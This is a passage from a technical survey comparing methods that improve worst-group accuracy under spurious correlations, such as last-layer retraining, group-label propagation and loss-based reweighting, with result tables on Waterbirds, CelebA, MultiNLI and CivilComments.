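where CE is the cross-entropy loss and $\tau_g$ is a confidence threshold for the predicted group. Nam and colleagues set the threshold to 0.95 for the group with the fewest labelled examples. They then adjust the other thresholds so that every group contributes about the same number of examples. With 5% of the CelebA validation labels, a single threshold let in about 105,000 images, of which 712 were blond men. The adjusted thresholds cut this to about 2,400 images, including 716 blond men, and raised the predictor's accuracy on the gender of blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%.

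Nam and colleagues divide the training split into thirds and train three predictors, each on two thirds, to label the remaining third. No predictor labels an example it has trained on, because it would tend to confirm its own earlier guesses. When they skipped this step on CelebA, with 10% of the validation labels, accuracy on blond men fell from 83.6% to 76.3%. Skipping it made little difference on Waterbirds.

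The last step is to train a new network on the training split with group DRO, treating the predicted groups as true. The method uses the labelled validation examples to choose the network's settings.

The table compares worst-group accuracies. The CivilComments figures are for the version with 16 overlapping groups. The group DRO results come from Nam and colleagues' own runs.

| Procedure | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
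|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread Spurious Attribute | validation split | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 5% of validation split | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Retraining on independent splits | validation split | 90.9% | 88.5% | 77.4% | 70.3% |
| DFR | validation split | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | training and validation splits | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

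Without any group labels on the training split, Spread Spurious Attribute did about as well as group DRO on every dataset. DFR, which had the same labels as Spread Spurious Attribute, was 3.9 points better on Waterbirds and 1.9 points worse on MultiNLI. The differences between the two on CelebA and CivilComments are no larger than the variation between runs.

The two methods differ more in training time. On a single graphics card, Nam and colleagues needed about nine hours to train the three Waterbirds predictors and another 2.3 hours to train the final network. DFR only fits a linear layer to saved features.

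### How few labels are enough

Nam et al. and Nguyen et al. both repeated their experiments with smaller parts of the validation split and compared their results with Just Train Twice, which uses group labels only to choose settings.

| Dataset | Share of validation split | Group labels | Just Train Twice | Spread Spurious Attribute | Independent splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 1,199 | 86.7% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
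| | 20% | 240 | 84.0% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| | 10% | 120 | 86.9% | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| | 5% | 60 | 76.0% | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | 100% | 19,867 | 81.1% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| | 20% | 3,973 | 81.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| | 10% | 1,987 | 81.1% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| | 5% | 993 | 82.2% | 86.7% | 87.3% |

Both newer methods lost only about one to three points with a twentieth of the labels. With 10% of the labels on Waterbirds, the attribute predictor was trained on 58 images, six of them from the worst group. With 5% on CelebA, the training half contained four blond men. The small Waterbirds samples benefit from the artificial balance of that dataset's validation split, since a random sample of 60 images from the training split would contain, on average, fewer than one waterbird on land.

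### Keeping the features and the last layer on separate data

The method of Nguyen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Divide the data into a part without group labels and a part with them, and set some of each aside for model selection.
2. Train a network by ERM on the part without group labels, and keep the version with the best average validation accuracy.
3. Freeze the feature extractor and refit the last layer with group DRO on the group-labelled part.
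4. Keep the version of the last layer with the best worst-group accuracy on the labelled examples set aside in the first step.

When only the validation split has group labels, half of it is used to refit the layer and the other half to select the model. This is close to DFR on validation data, except that group DRO replaces logistic regression on balanced subsets. The fitting procedure had a large effect in these experiments. On the same MultiNLI features, group DRO gave 78.0% worst-group accuracy and retraining on a balanced subset gave 64.0%. DFR, which uses an $\ell_1$ penalty and repeated subsets, does much better than 64.0%.

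When the training split has group labels, a fraction $p$ of it is used to refit the last layer and the rest to train the features. The next table shows worst-group accuracy for different values of $p$. The second-to-last row is a control that refits the last layer on all the data used to train the features. The group DRO figures for the first three datasets come from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Fraction for the last layer | Expected waterbirds on land | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
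|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | – | 88.9% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 6 | 83.5% | 90.3% | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| 30% | 17 | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| 50% | 28 | 89.5% | 88.2% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| All data, reused | 56 | 75.2% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Group DRO on the whole network | 56 | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 70.5% |

With 30% of the training labels, the split method scored higher than group DRO on both image datasets, about the same on MultiNLI and about two points lower on CivilComments. Its lead on Waterbirds disappears when both methods adjust for group size, with group DRO reaching 90.5% and the split method 90.3%.

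The best fraction varies because a larger one gives the last layer more rare examples but leaves fewer examples for learning the features. On Waterbirds, increasing the fraction from 10% to 30% raised worst-group accuracy by six points but lowered average accuracy from 95.4% to 90.8%. On MultiNLI, increasing it from 30% to 50% lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.5 points.

The control did far worse than the 30% split on three of the four datasets, even though it had more than three times as many labelled examples for the last layer. On Waterbirds the gap was 14 points, versus 2.7 in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison of reused and validation data. The two experiments used different fitting procedures, so how much reuse hurts performance evidently depends on the procedure as well as the data.

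Nguyen and colleagues attribute the harm from reusing training data to memorisation. Their Waterbirds counts fit this explanation: before the last layer was refitted, the network correctly classified all 38 waterbirds on land in its own training data, but only 8 of the 18 in the held-out slice. The CelebA results fit less well, because the network correctly classified only 46.3% of the blond men it had trained on, against 35.5% of the held-out ones, so it had not simply memorised them. Reuse still did badly on CelebA, which suggests that the features of training images can be a poor basis for refitting the last layer even when the network gets many of those images wrong.

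### What the generalisation bound explains

A theoretical bound shows why the smallest group matters so much. Let $R_g(f)$ be the expected loss of a linear classifier $f$ on group $g$, and $\hat R_g(f)$ its average loss on the $n_g$ examples of that group used for fitting. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every linear classifier whose weight vector has length at most $B$ satisfies

$$\max_g\bigl(R_g(f)-\hat R_g(f)\bigr)\le\max_g\left[\frac{2B}{n_g}\lVert X_g\rVert_F+3(\ln 2+B)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{2n_g}}\right].$$

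Here $X_g$ is the matrix of the group's features and $\lVert X_g\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If no feature vector is longer than 1, both terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. The group with the fewest examples therefore sets the bound, and halving it takes four times as many examples of that group. Extra examples of common groups don't lower the bound. The argument requires the features to be fixed before the labelled examples arrive, which is true only if the extractor has not trained on those examples.

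Nguyen and colleagues intend the bound as a guide to design and don't expect its numerical values to be informative. They also measured the gap between training and test loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, the gap fell from 0.206 at a 10% split to 0.020 at 30% and 0.018 at 50%, in line with the bound. On CelebA, it was 0.038, 0.006 and 0.076 at the same splits, and the bound does not predict the rise at 50%.

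A separate experiment supports the emphasis on rare examples. Nguyen and colleagues cut every group in the 30% slice to the size of the smallest, which left 72 images on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy there fell only from 88.9% to 87.6%. On CelebA the same cut left 1,692 images, and worst-group accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.7%.

### The price of a random slice

The Waterbirds training split has 56 waterbirds on land, so a random 30% of it should contain about 17. The slice in the experiment had 18, which left 38 for training the features. Finding those 18 by labelling the whole slice takes 1,439 group labels. Since the class labels are already known, an annotator could check only the 328 waterbirds in the slice, and then enough landbirds to find a similar number on water. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this kind of filtering. The validation split has balanced backgrounds, so checking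 266 waterbirds there yields 133 on land.

The 30% figure also omits the group labels used for model selection, which covered the entire validation split. On Waterbirds, the method used 1,439 training labels and 1,199 validation labels, 2,638 in total, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%. The same method reached 90.9% with the validation labels alone. On CelebA, adding 48,831 training labels to the 19,867 validation labels raised worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 90.6%. If a group-labelled validation split already exists, labelling a random part of the training split as well brings little benefit on these benchmarks for the number of labels it requires.

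### Group labels in model selection

Many methods described as needing no group labels for training still use them to choose settings. One example is *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which trains a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network, counting each of these examples several times. The method relies on the first network learning the spurious correlation before it fits the exceptions. On CelebA, the collected errors included 94.7% of the blond men, who made up 9.4% of the errors but only 0.9% of the training data.

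Neither network trains on group labels, but Liu and colleagues use worst-group accuracy on the validation split to choose how long to train the first network, how heavily to weight its errors and how strongly to regularise. They also tested making these choices by average validation accuracy. The comparison also included CVaR DRO, which minimises the loss on the hardest fraction of the examples, and Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased network to identify minority examples.

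| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without group labels, Just Train Twice lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, which left it below plain ERM tuned with group labels (72.6% and 47.2%). Tuning for average accuracy typically favoured weaker regularisation and longer training. A first network trained this way fits the rare examples too, so its errors no longer identify them.

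Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) also list the 40.6% figure in *SAGE*, among results obtained without group labels. They credit it to a 2022 paper on another method, MaskTune, but it comes from Liu and colleagues' 2021 experiments. The average accuracy beside it, 88.0%, matches the run tuned with group labels, so the row appears to combine two different models. Nguyen and colleagues misreport the tuned CelebA result in their tables as 88.1% instead of 81.1%.

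### Fitting and tuning on the same labels

A method that needs group labels for tuning could also train on them, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should use them to find a better model. Benchmark results mostly support this. With the same validation labels, DFR beats Just Train Twice by 6.2 points on Waterbirds, 7.2 on CelebA, 2.1 on MultiNLI and 0.8 on CivilComments. But the two methods differ in more than how they use the labels, and training on the labels does not always give better results. Correct-n-Contrast, which uses group labels only for tuning, reaches 88.8% on CelebA, about the same as DFR.

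A model's accuracy on the examples it was fitted to is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. A layer with a weak penalty can fit a few rare examples perfectly, so choosing the penalty by accuracy on those examples would favour a weak one. DFR avoids this by fitting the layer on one half of the validation split and choosing the penalty on the other, but it then refits on the whole split, which leaves no fresh labelled examples for checking the result. Spread Spurious Attribute reuses labels less directly. It never trains its final network on the validation images, but it uses half of them to train the predictor that supplies the network's group labels.

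With very few labels, even a clean division between training and model selection works badly. Five per cent of the Waterbirds validation split contains about seven waterbirds on land, so one more mistake changes the accuracy on that group by 14 points. Nguyen and colleagues did not split such small sets. They fitted the last layer to all the labelled examples, selected it by worst-group accuracy on those same examples, and relied on a small linear layer and a strong $\ell_2$ penalty to prevent overfitting. Their 87.8% on Waterbirds shows that this can work, and the benchmark has a separate test split to confirm it. Someone with only 60 labelled images would have no such check.

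### What wrong group labels do

All of these methods assume that the group labels are correct. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, tested last-layer retraining with some of these labels wrong. They randomly flipped the spurious attribute labels in the half of the validation split used for fitting and left the class labels unchanged.

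Even a low error rate can fill a rare group with the wrong examples. Suppose a group has $n$ examples, the other group in the same class has $N$, and a fraction $p$ of the attribute labels are flipped. The share of wrong examples in the group as labelled is then

$$\frac{pN}{(1-p)n+pN}.$$

Half of the CelebA validation split has 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women. If 5% of the labels are wrong, about 86 of the men are still labelled as men, but about 72 of the women are too, so 45% of the "blond men" are women. A subset balanced using these labels is therefore not balanced across the true groups. Under simplifying assumptions about the features, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy declines steadily as the error rate rises, and at 50% it is no better than without balancing.

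The table gives worst-group accuracies for last-layer retraining on balanced subsets. The second row gives the formula's result for the smallest group in each dataset. The CivilComments figures are for the four-group version.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 92.1% | 86.1% | 73.2% | 80.7% |
| Wrong examples in the smallest group at 5% error | 5% | 45% | 70% | 7% |
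| 5% of labels wrong | 91.7% | 84.1% | 68.0% | 80.4% |
| 10% wrong | 92.1% | 83.0% | 65.9% | 81.1% |
| 20% wrong | 92.4% | 78.8% | 65.3% | 81.3% |
| Retraining without balancing | 87.4% | 44.3% | 65.4% | 58.6% |

The damage closely follows the second row. It was greatest on MultiNLI, where balancing barely helped with 10% of the labels wrong. Waterbirds and CivilComments were unaffected because the attribute is roughly balanced within their smaller class, so the errors largely cancel out. The Waterbirds result therefore doesn't show that retraining works with bad labels, since results with a naturally skewed validation set would be more like those on CelebA. Upweighting the rare groups instead of subsetting gave similar results. Averaging ten fits, as DFR does, did not help either, and CelebA accuracy still fell from 87.3% to 77.3% at the highest error rate.

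Stromberg and colleagues also propose a method that fits the last layer without group labels, by finding likely minority examples from the mistakes of a heavily penalised linear layer. It scored 83.5% on CelebA and 68.5% on MultiNLI. They say it beats methods that use group labels when only 5% of those labels are wrong, but on these two datasets it beats both subsetting and upweighting only when at least 10% are wrong. They tuned every method on a second half of the validation split with correct group labels, and errors in those labels would probably do further harm.

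Predicted labels are another source of errors. With 5% of the CelebA validation labels, the predictor in Spread Spurious Attribute correctly predicted the gender of 75.7% of blond men and 92.7% of blond women. At these rates, the training split would have about 1,050 blond men labelled correctly and about 1,670 blond women labelled as men. The final network still reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy, about three points below the result with all the validation labels. Group DRO on a large training split can evidently tolerate a group with many mislabelled examples.

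More recent results with predicted labels are mixed. *SpurCon* (2026) spreads attribute labels from ten hand-labelled images per group. Its predictions separate the two attribute values well on Waterbirds, with an area under the ROC curve of 95.4%, but less well on a set of skin lesion images, with 80.9%. The full method still beat its baseline when 20% of the hand-made labels were wrong. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, which finds groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions behind a network's predictions. Its labels were nearly perfect on simple artificial images but considerably less accurate on more realistic data. Correction methods usually worked less well with these labels than with true ones.

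Wrong class labels are a separate problem. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small group-labelled set to set the weight of each held-out example. Flipping up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out data reduced worst-group accuracy only slightly, as long as the group-labelled set stayed clean. The paper therefore advises spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of that set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* introduces a harder test, in which up to 60% of the class labels in minority groups are wrong and all other labels are left unchanged. It also notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled images.

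## Holding back training data without group labels: class balancing, loss weighting and disagreement

Spreading group labels from a few examples to many still requires someone to know what the spurious attribute is. Four methods from 2023 fit the last layer with class labels alone. Class-balanced retraining balances the classes but not the groups. Automatic Feature Reweighting gives more weight to examples that the trained network predicts poorly. Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) selects examples on which two versions of the network disagree, and loss-based resampling selects those with very high or very low losses. All but class-balanced retraining still use group labels to choose their settings.

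### Class-balanced retraining

LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on class-balanced batches from one of three sources: reused training data, a held-out 5% of the training split, or half of the validation split. They also balanced the classes when training the feature extractors. The table gives worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs. The CivilComments results use the four-group version of the dataset.

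| Procedure | Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes | – | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Class-balanced retraining | training split, reused | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Class-balanced retraining | 5% of training split, held out | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |
| Class-balanced retraining | half of validation split | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
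| Unbalanced retraining | half of validation split | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| DFR | half of validation split | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On validation data, class balancing matched DFR on Waterbirds and nearly matched it on CivilComments. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 41.9% to 73.7%, still 13 points below DFR, and had no effect on MultiNLI.

The group counts explain this pattern. The Waterbirds validation split has balanced backgrounds, so balancing its classes also balances the groups. On CivilComments, class balancing gives each of the four groups between 19% and 31% of the draws. On CelebA, blond men still make up only 3% of the draws because there are far more blond women. The three classes of MultiNLI are already equally common, so balancing them doesn't change the group proportions.

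Small changes in the number of minority examples can greatly affect worst-group accuracy on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues started from a balanced set of 368 validation images, 92 from each group, and replaced varying numbers of the blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 61.1% with about two blond men left, 78.2% with 23 and 88.7% with all 92. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, similar replacements changed worst-group accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

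### Training on 95% and refitting on 5%

The held-out slice in the table comes from an experiment on how best to use a fixed amount of labelled data. LaBonte and colleagues divided the training split at random, trained the whole network on 95% of it and refitted the last layer on the other 5%. They tuned no settings, so the procedure used no group labels at any stage.

Compared with class-balanced ERM on the whole training split, this raised worst-group accuracy by about 8 points on CelebA and 20 on CivilComments, made no difference on Waterbirds, and lowered accuracy by 3 points on MultiNLI. The paper gives the largest gain as 17 points, which is consistent with another of its tables. That table reports the best result over four splits, with accuracy rising from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments and from 72.6% to 77.4% on Waterbirds. In both tables, CivilComments gained most and MultiNLI lost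 accuracy.

On CelebA and CivilComments, the 5% slice of the training data worked as well for reweighting as half of the validation split, provided the extractor had not trained on that slice. On Waterbirds, the slice did far worse than the validation data because the slice has only about 240 images, of which roughly three are waterbirds on land.

Refitting on reused training data, with the same class balancing, did not beat ERM on any dataset by more than the variation between runs. LaBonte and colleagues left open why a held-out slice with the same skew as the rest of the training data should help. Hill and colleagues later took up that question.

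They suggest that retraining failed on MultiNLI because the extractor needed the missing 5% of the data. Their evidence is that adding half of the validation split to the training data raised ERM's accuracy on MultiNLI from 67.4% to 69.2%. But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because worst-group accuracy still fell to 64.7% when the extractor had the full training split and only the last layer was refitted on validation data. Refitting on data with so few negated entailments and neutral pairs seems to lower worst-group accuracy by itself.

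Class balancing is optional in the first stage. With an extractor from ordinary ERM, class-balanced retraining on validation data reached 71.1% on CelebA and 78.4% on CivilComments, about two points lower than with a class-balanced extractor. Someone who already has a trained network can therefore apply the method without training a new one.

### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Class balancing treats all examples in a class alike. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) use the network's mistakes to distinguish between them. They train a network by ERM on 80% of the training split until it converges, then freeze the feature extractor and refit the last layer on the remaining 20%. Because the ERM network was not trained on this 20%, it does noticeably worse on the minority examples there. Just Train Twice has to stop training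 early to find such examples, but this method does not.

Each held-out example $i$, with class $y_i$, gets the weight

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_j}}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct class, and $M$ is the number of held-out examples. The constant $\gamma\ge 0$ sets how strongly low confidence raises the weight. The factor $\beta_{y}$, which is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, balances the classes. The denominator makes the weights sum to one. With $\gamma=0$, only the class balancing remains.

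Suppose $\gamma=4$ and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water, but 0.10 for a waterbird on land. Before normalisation, and leaving out the class factor they share, their weights are $e^{-3.8}\approx 0.022$ and $e^{-0.4}\approx 0.67$, so the waterbird on land counts 30 times as much. A 20% slice of the Waterbirds training split has about 211 waterbirds on water and 11 on land. If every image in each group had the same probability as its example here, the 11 images on land would carry 61% of their class's weight, although they are only 5% of its images.

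Qiu and colleagues compute the weights once and then minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mu_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\phi)+\lambda\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\phi$ the new last layer and $\hat\phi$ the old one. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the new layer close to the old one so that it doesn't sacrifice the majority groups to a few hard examples.

The table shows their worst-group accuracies, using the 16-group version of CivilComments. On the chest X-ray data, the network detects pneumonia, and the spurious attribute is which of two collections an image comes from. Most of the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers.

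| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 4.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 52.3% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 56.0% |
| DFR on validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 59.8% |

Automatic Feature Reweighting came within three points of DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments without using group labels for fitting. It added 6% to the training time of ERM on average, whereas Just Train Twice tripled it. Varying the share of data held out from 10% to 50% made little difference, with worst-group accuracy between 88.8% and 90.4% on Waterbirds and between 80.9% and 84.2% on CelebA.

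The method falls furthest behind DFR on CelebA, by about six points. The network does badly there on blond women as well as blond men, and the women outnumber the men by about 16 to one. With $\gamma=0$, blond men get too little weight. With $\gamma=4$, blond women get so much weight that accuracy drops on people who aren't blond. When Qiu and colleagues used true group labels to balance the weights on the same slice, worst-group accuracy reached 86%. They also trained a small neural network to find balanced weights from the class labels and the ERM predictions, but it failed. This suggests that the predictions don't contain enough information to separate the groups.

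Exact balance may not always be necessary. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated how a linear classifier would perform under many mixes of four groups, assuming normally distributed features. The balanced mix had an average accuracy of 92.1% over the groups, and a tenth of all the mixes they tried reached at least 91.8%. Because these figures are averages over the groups, a mix with a high score could still have low accuracy on one group.

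### Selecting examples by disagreement

SELF refits the last layer on a small number of selected examples. LaBonte and colleagues took these from half of the validation split, so its published results don't come from held-out training data. In the main version, they compare the final ERM network with a copy saved after 10%, 20% or 50% of training. They measure disagreement on each held-out example as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' class probabilities. They keep the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the largest disagreement and obtain class labels only for those. They then finetune the last layer on these examples with balanced classes, starting from its existing weights because a layer trained from scratch would easily overfit such a small set.

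A simplified model shows why disagreement should pick out minority examples. Suppose each network's score for an image is $a\,\phi_{\text{core}}+b\,\phi_{\text{spu}}$ plus terms that are the same for both networks. The core feature $\phi_{\text{core}}$ might reflect the bird and the spurious feature $\phi_{\text{spu}}$ the background. If $a+b$ is also the same for both, their scores differ by

$$f_{\text{final}}-f_{\text{early}}=(b_{\text{final}}-b_{\text{early}})(\phi_{\text{spu}}-\phi_{\text{core}}).$$

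For a waterbird on water, the two features have the same sign and partly cancel in the second bracket. For a waterbird on land, they have opposite signs, so their sizes add. If both features have size 1, the bracket is 0 for the bird on water and −2 for the bird on land. It doesn't matter which network relies more on the background, as long as one of them does.

LaBonte and colleagues compared this version with several others. One measures disagreement between the final network and the same network with parts of its last layer randomly switched off (dropout). Two others select the examples with the highest loss, under either the final or the early-stopped network, and so need class labels for all the held-out data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then the percentage of the reweighting set that belongs to the worst groups, which is an expected percentage for random selection. Waterbirds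 and MultiNLI each have two groups that count as worst.

| Reweighting set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 91.1 / 50 | 80.2 / 1 | 80.5 / 7 | 65.0 / 2 |
| Highest loss, final network | 92.6 / 45 | 83.0 / 25 | 62.7 / 51 | 72.2 / 4 |
| Highest loss, early-stopped network | 92.2 / 45 | 80.4 / 7 | 65.8 / 37 | 73.3 / 20 |
| Disagreement, dropout | 92.3 / 55 | 85.7 / 13 | 69.9 / 13 | 68.7 / 3 |
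| Disagreement, early-stopped network | 93.0 / 67 | 83.9 / 2 | 79.1 / 24 | 70.7 / 4 |
| DFR | 92.4 / 50 | 87.0 / 25 | 81.8 / 25 | 70.8 / 33 |

Disagreement with the early-stopped network comes within about three points of DFR on all four datasets and raises the share of worst-group examples on each. The increase is clearest on CivilComments, from 7% to 24%. On CelebA, however, only 2% of the selected images showed blond men, and random selection reached 80.2%, well above the 73.7% from class-balanced retraining on all the held-out data. Much of SELF's advantage on CelebA may therefore come from finetuning on a small set with well-chosen settings, although the random results varied a lot between runs.

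Worst-group accuracy also depends on how disagreement is measured. Switching to total variation distance, the measure in LaBonte and colleagues' proof, lowered it from 83.9% to 72.9% on CelebA and from 70.7% to 66.3% on MultiNLI.

### Why misclassified examples fail on CivilComments

Selecting high-loss examples on CivilComments produced a reweighting set in which half the comments came from the worst group (toxic comments that mention an identity). But worst-group accuracy was only 62.7%, about 18 points lower than with random selection.

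LaBonte and colleagues found that the selected comments were too hard for the last layer to learn. After finetuning, it classified only 0.4% of them correctly, compared with 58.1% of the comments selected by disagreement and 91.1% of those selected at random. A high loss can mean that a comment is ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and a new last layer on fixed features can't correct for that.

Selection with an early-stopped network also shares a weakness with Just Train Twice, because it works only if the network's early mistakes point to minority examples. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy falls as training goes on, so the early network is less biased and its mistakes are a poorer guide. Disagreement doesn't depend on the order in which the network learns.

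However, the failure can't be due to difficulty alone, because on MultiNLI the last layer also fitted almost none of the high-loss examples, yet selecting them gave the best results of any version of SELF, 72.2% and 73.3%.

### Loss-based resampling

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, combine high-loss examples with low-loss ones. They train a network with balanced classes on about 80% of the training data and run it on the rest. In each class, they take the misclassified examples with the highest losses as stand-ins for the minority group and an equal number of correctly classified examples with the lowest losses as stand-ins for the majority. They then fit a new last layer to this set, which has about 120 images on Waterbirds and 2,800 on CelebA. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite rule, but the abstract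 and the authors' reasoning support this one.)

Taking equal numbers addresses a weakness of Automatic Feature Reweighting, which can leave most of the total weight on a very large majority group even if each of its examples has a small weight. To test the method, Ghaznavi and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with different strengths of correlation. Their CelebA task was to tell blond hair from black hair, so the worst-group accuracies below aren't comparable with those above.

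| Correlation in training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: resampling | Waterbirds: DFR | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: resampling | CelebA: DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 91.6% | 62.2% | 83.9% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 61.1% | 85.4% | 77.2% |
| 95% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 88.8% | 57.2% | 79.4% | 76.1% |
| 100% | 30.3% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 40.0% | 82.8% | 74.4% |

On Waterbirds, the method is most useful when the correlation is strong. At a correlation of 70% it did worse than ERM, because many of the network's mistakes then have nothing to do with the background. At the usual 95%, choosing at random among the correct and incorrect examples of each class, instead of ranking them by loss, reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.9% to 67.5%.

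In the table's 100% correlation setting, the held-out data still had a correlation of 95%, so the rare examples did not come from a random slice of the training data. The comparison with DFR on CelebA is doubtful because DFR lost at every strength of correlation despite having the true group labels, which suggests that the baseline was poorly fitted.

A successor, EVaLS, also removes group labels from model selection. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, divide the validation split in two. They fit the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples in each class from one part. They divide the other part into artificial groups, called environments, by looking for a partition on which the ERM network's predictions behave very differently, and choose the settings with the best accuracy on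 the worst environment. This works only if the environments differ in their share of minority examples. On the datasets with spurious correlations, that share differed between the two environments of a class by 28.7 percentage points on average.

### Choosing settings with few group labels or none

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds on Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) with a method called MARLA. MARLA holds out 20% of the training split and weights its examples by $e^{\gamma(1-\hat p_i)}$, which is AFR's formula without the class factor. It then finds the few directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most, and lets the last layer change only along those. This restriction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 82.0% to 90.1%.

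All of these methods need class labels to train the network in the first place. Their other requirements differ.

| Method | Reweighting set in the published results | Class labels on that data | Group labels for model selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining | 5% of training split, or half of validation split | all | none |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 20% of training split | all | validation split |
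| SELF, by disagreement | half of validation split | 20 to 500 examples | other half of validation split |
| Loss-based resampling | about 20% of training data | all | validation data |
| EVaLS | part of validation split | all | none |
| MARLA | 20% of training split | all | optional |

SELF needs more labels than its 20 to 500 examples, because the half of the validation split used for tuning has both class and group labels. That half contains about 600 images for Waterbirds and 9,900 for CelebA.

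Both Automatic Feature Reweighting and SELF can work with far fewer group labels. Qiu and colleagues came close to their full improvement on Waterbirds with five labelled images, while DFR, fitted to the same five, did worse than ERM. With few labels, their method beat DFR on three of four datasets, but on CelebA DFR overtook it as the number of labels grew. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF kept most of its accuracy with 1% of the labels (6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA). A random sample of 99 CelebA images contains, on average, fewer than one blond man, so it can hardly measure accuracy on the worst group, and most of the settings being compared must therefore have been good already.

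Qiu and colleagues searched values of $\gamma$ from 4 to 20 on Waterbirds but from 1 to 3 on CelebA. When they fixed $\gamma$ in advance, with no penalty and 100 training steps, no value suited both datasets.

| $\gamma$ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |

Most of these results are still far better than ERM. But someone with a new dataset and no group labels would not know which $\gamma$ to use, and a poor choice could lower the result by 10 to 20 points.

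Gourabathina and colleagues ran their tests without any group labels and chose settings by accuracy on the worst class. The worst-group accuracies below come from their own runs.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| SELF | 77.4% | 43.6% | 36.9% | 20.9% |
| EVaLS | 80.7% | 58.3% | 38.9% | 40.6% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 69.7% |

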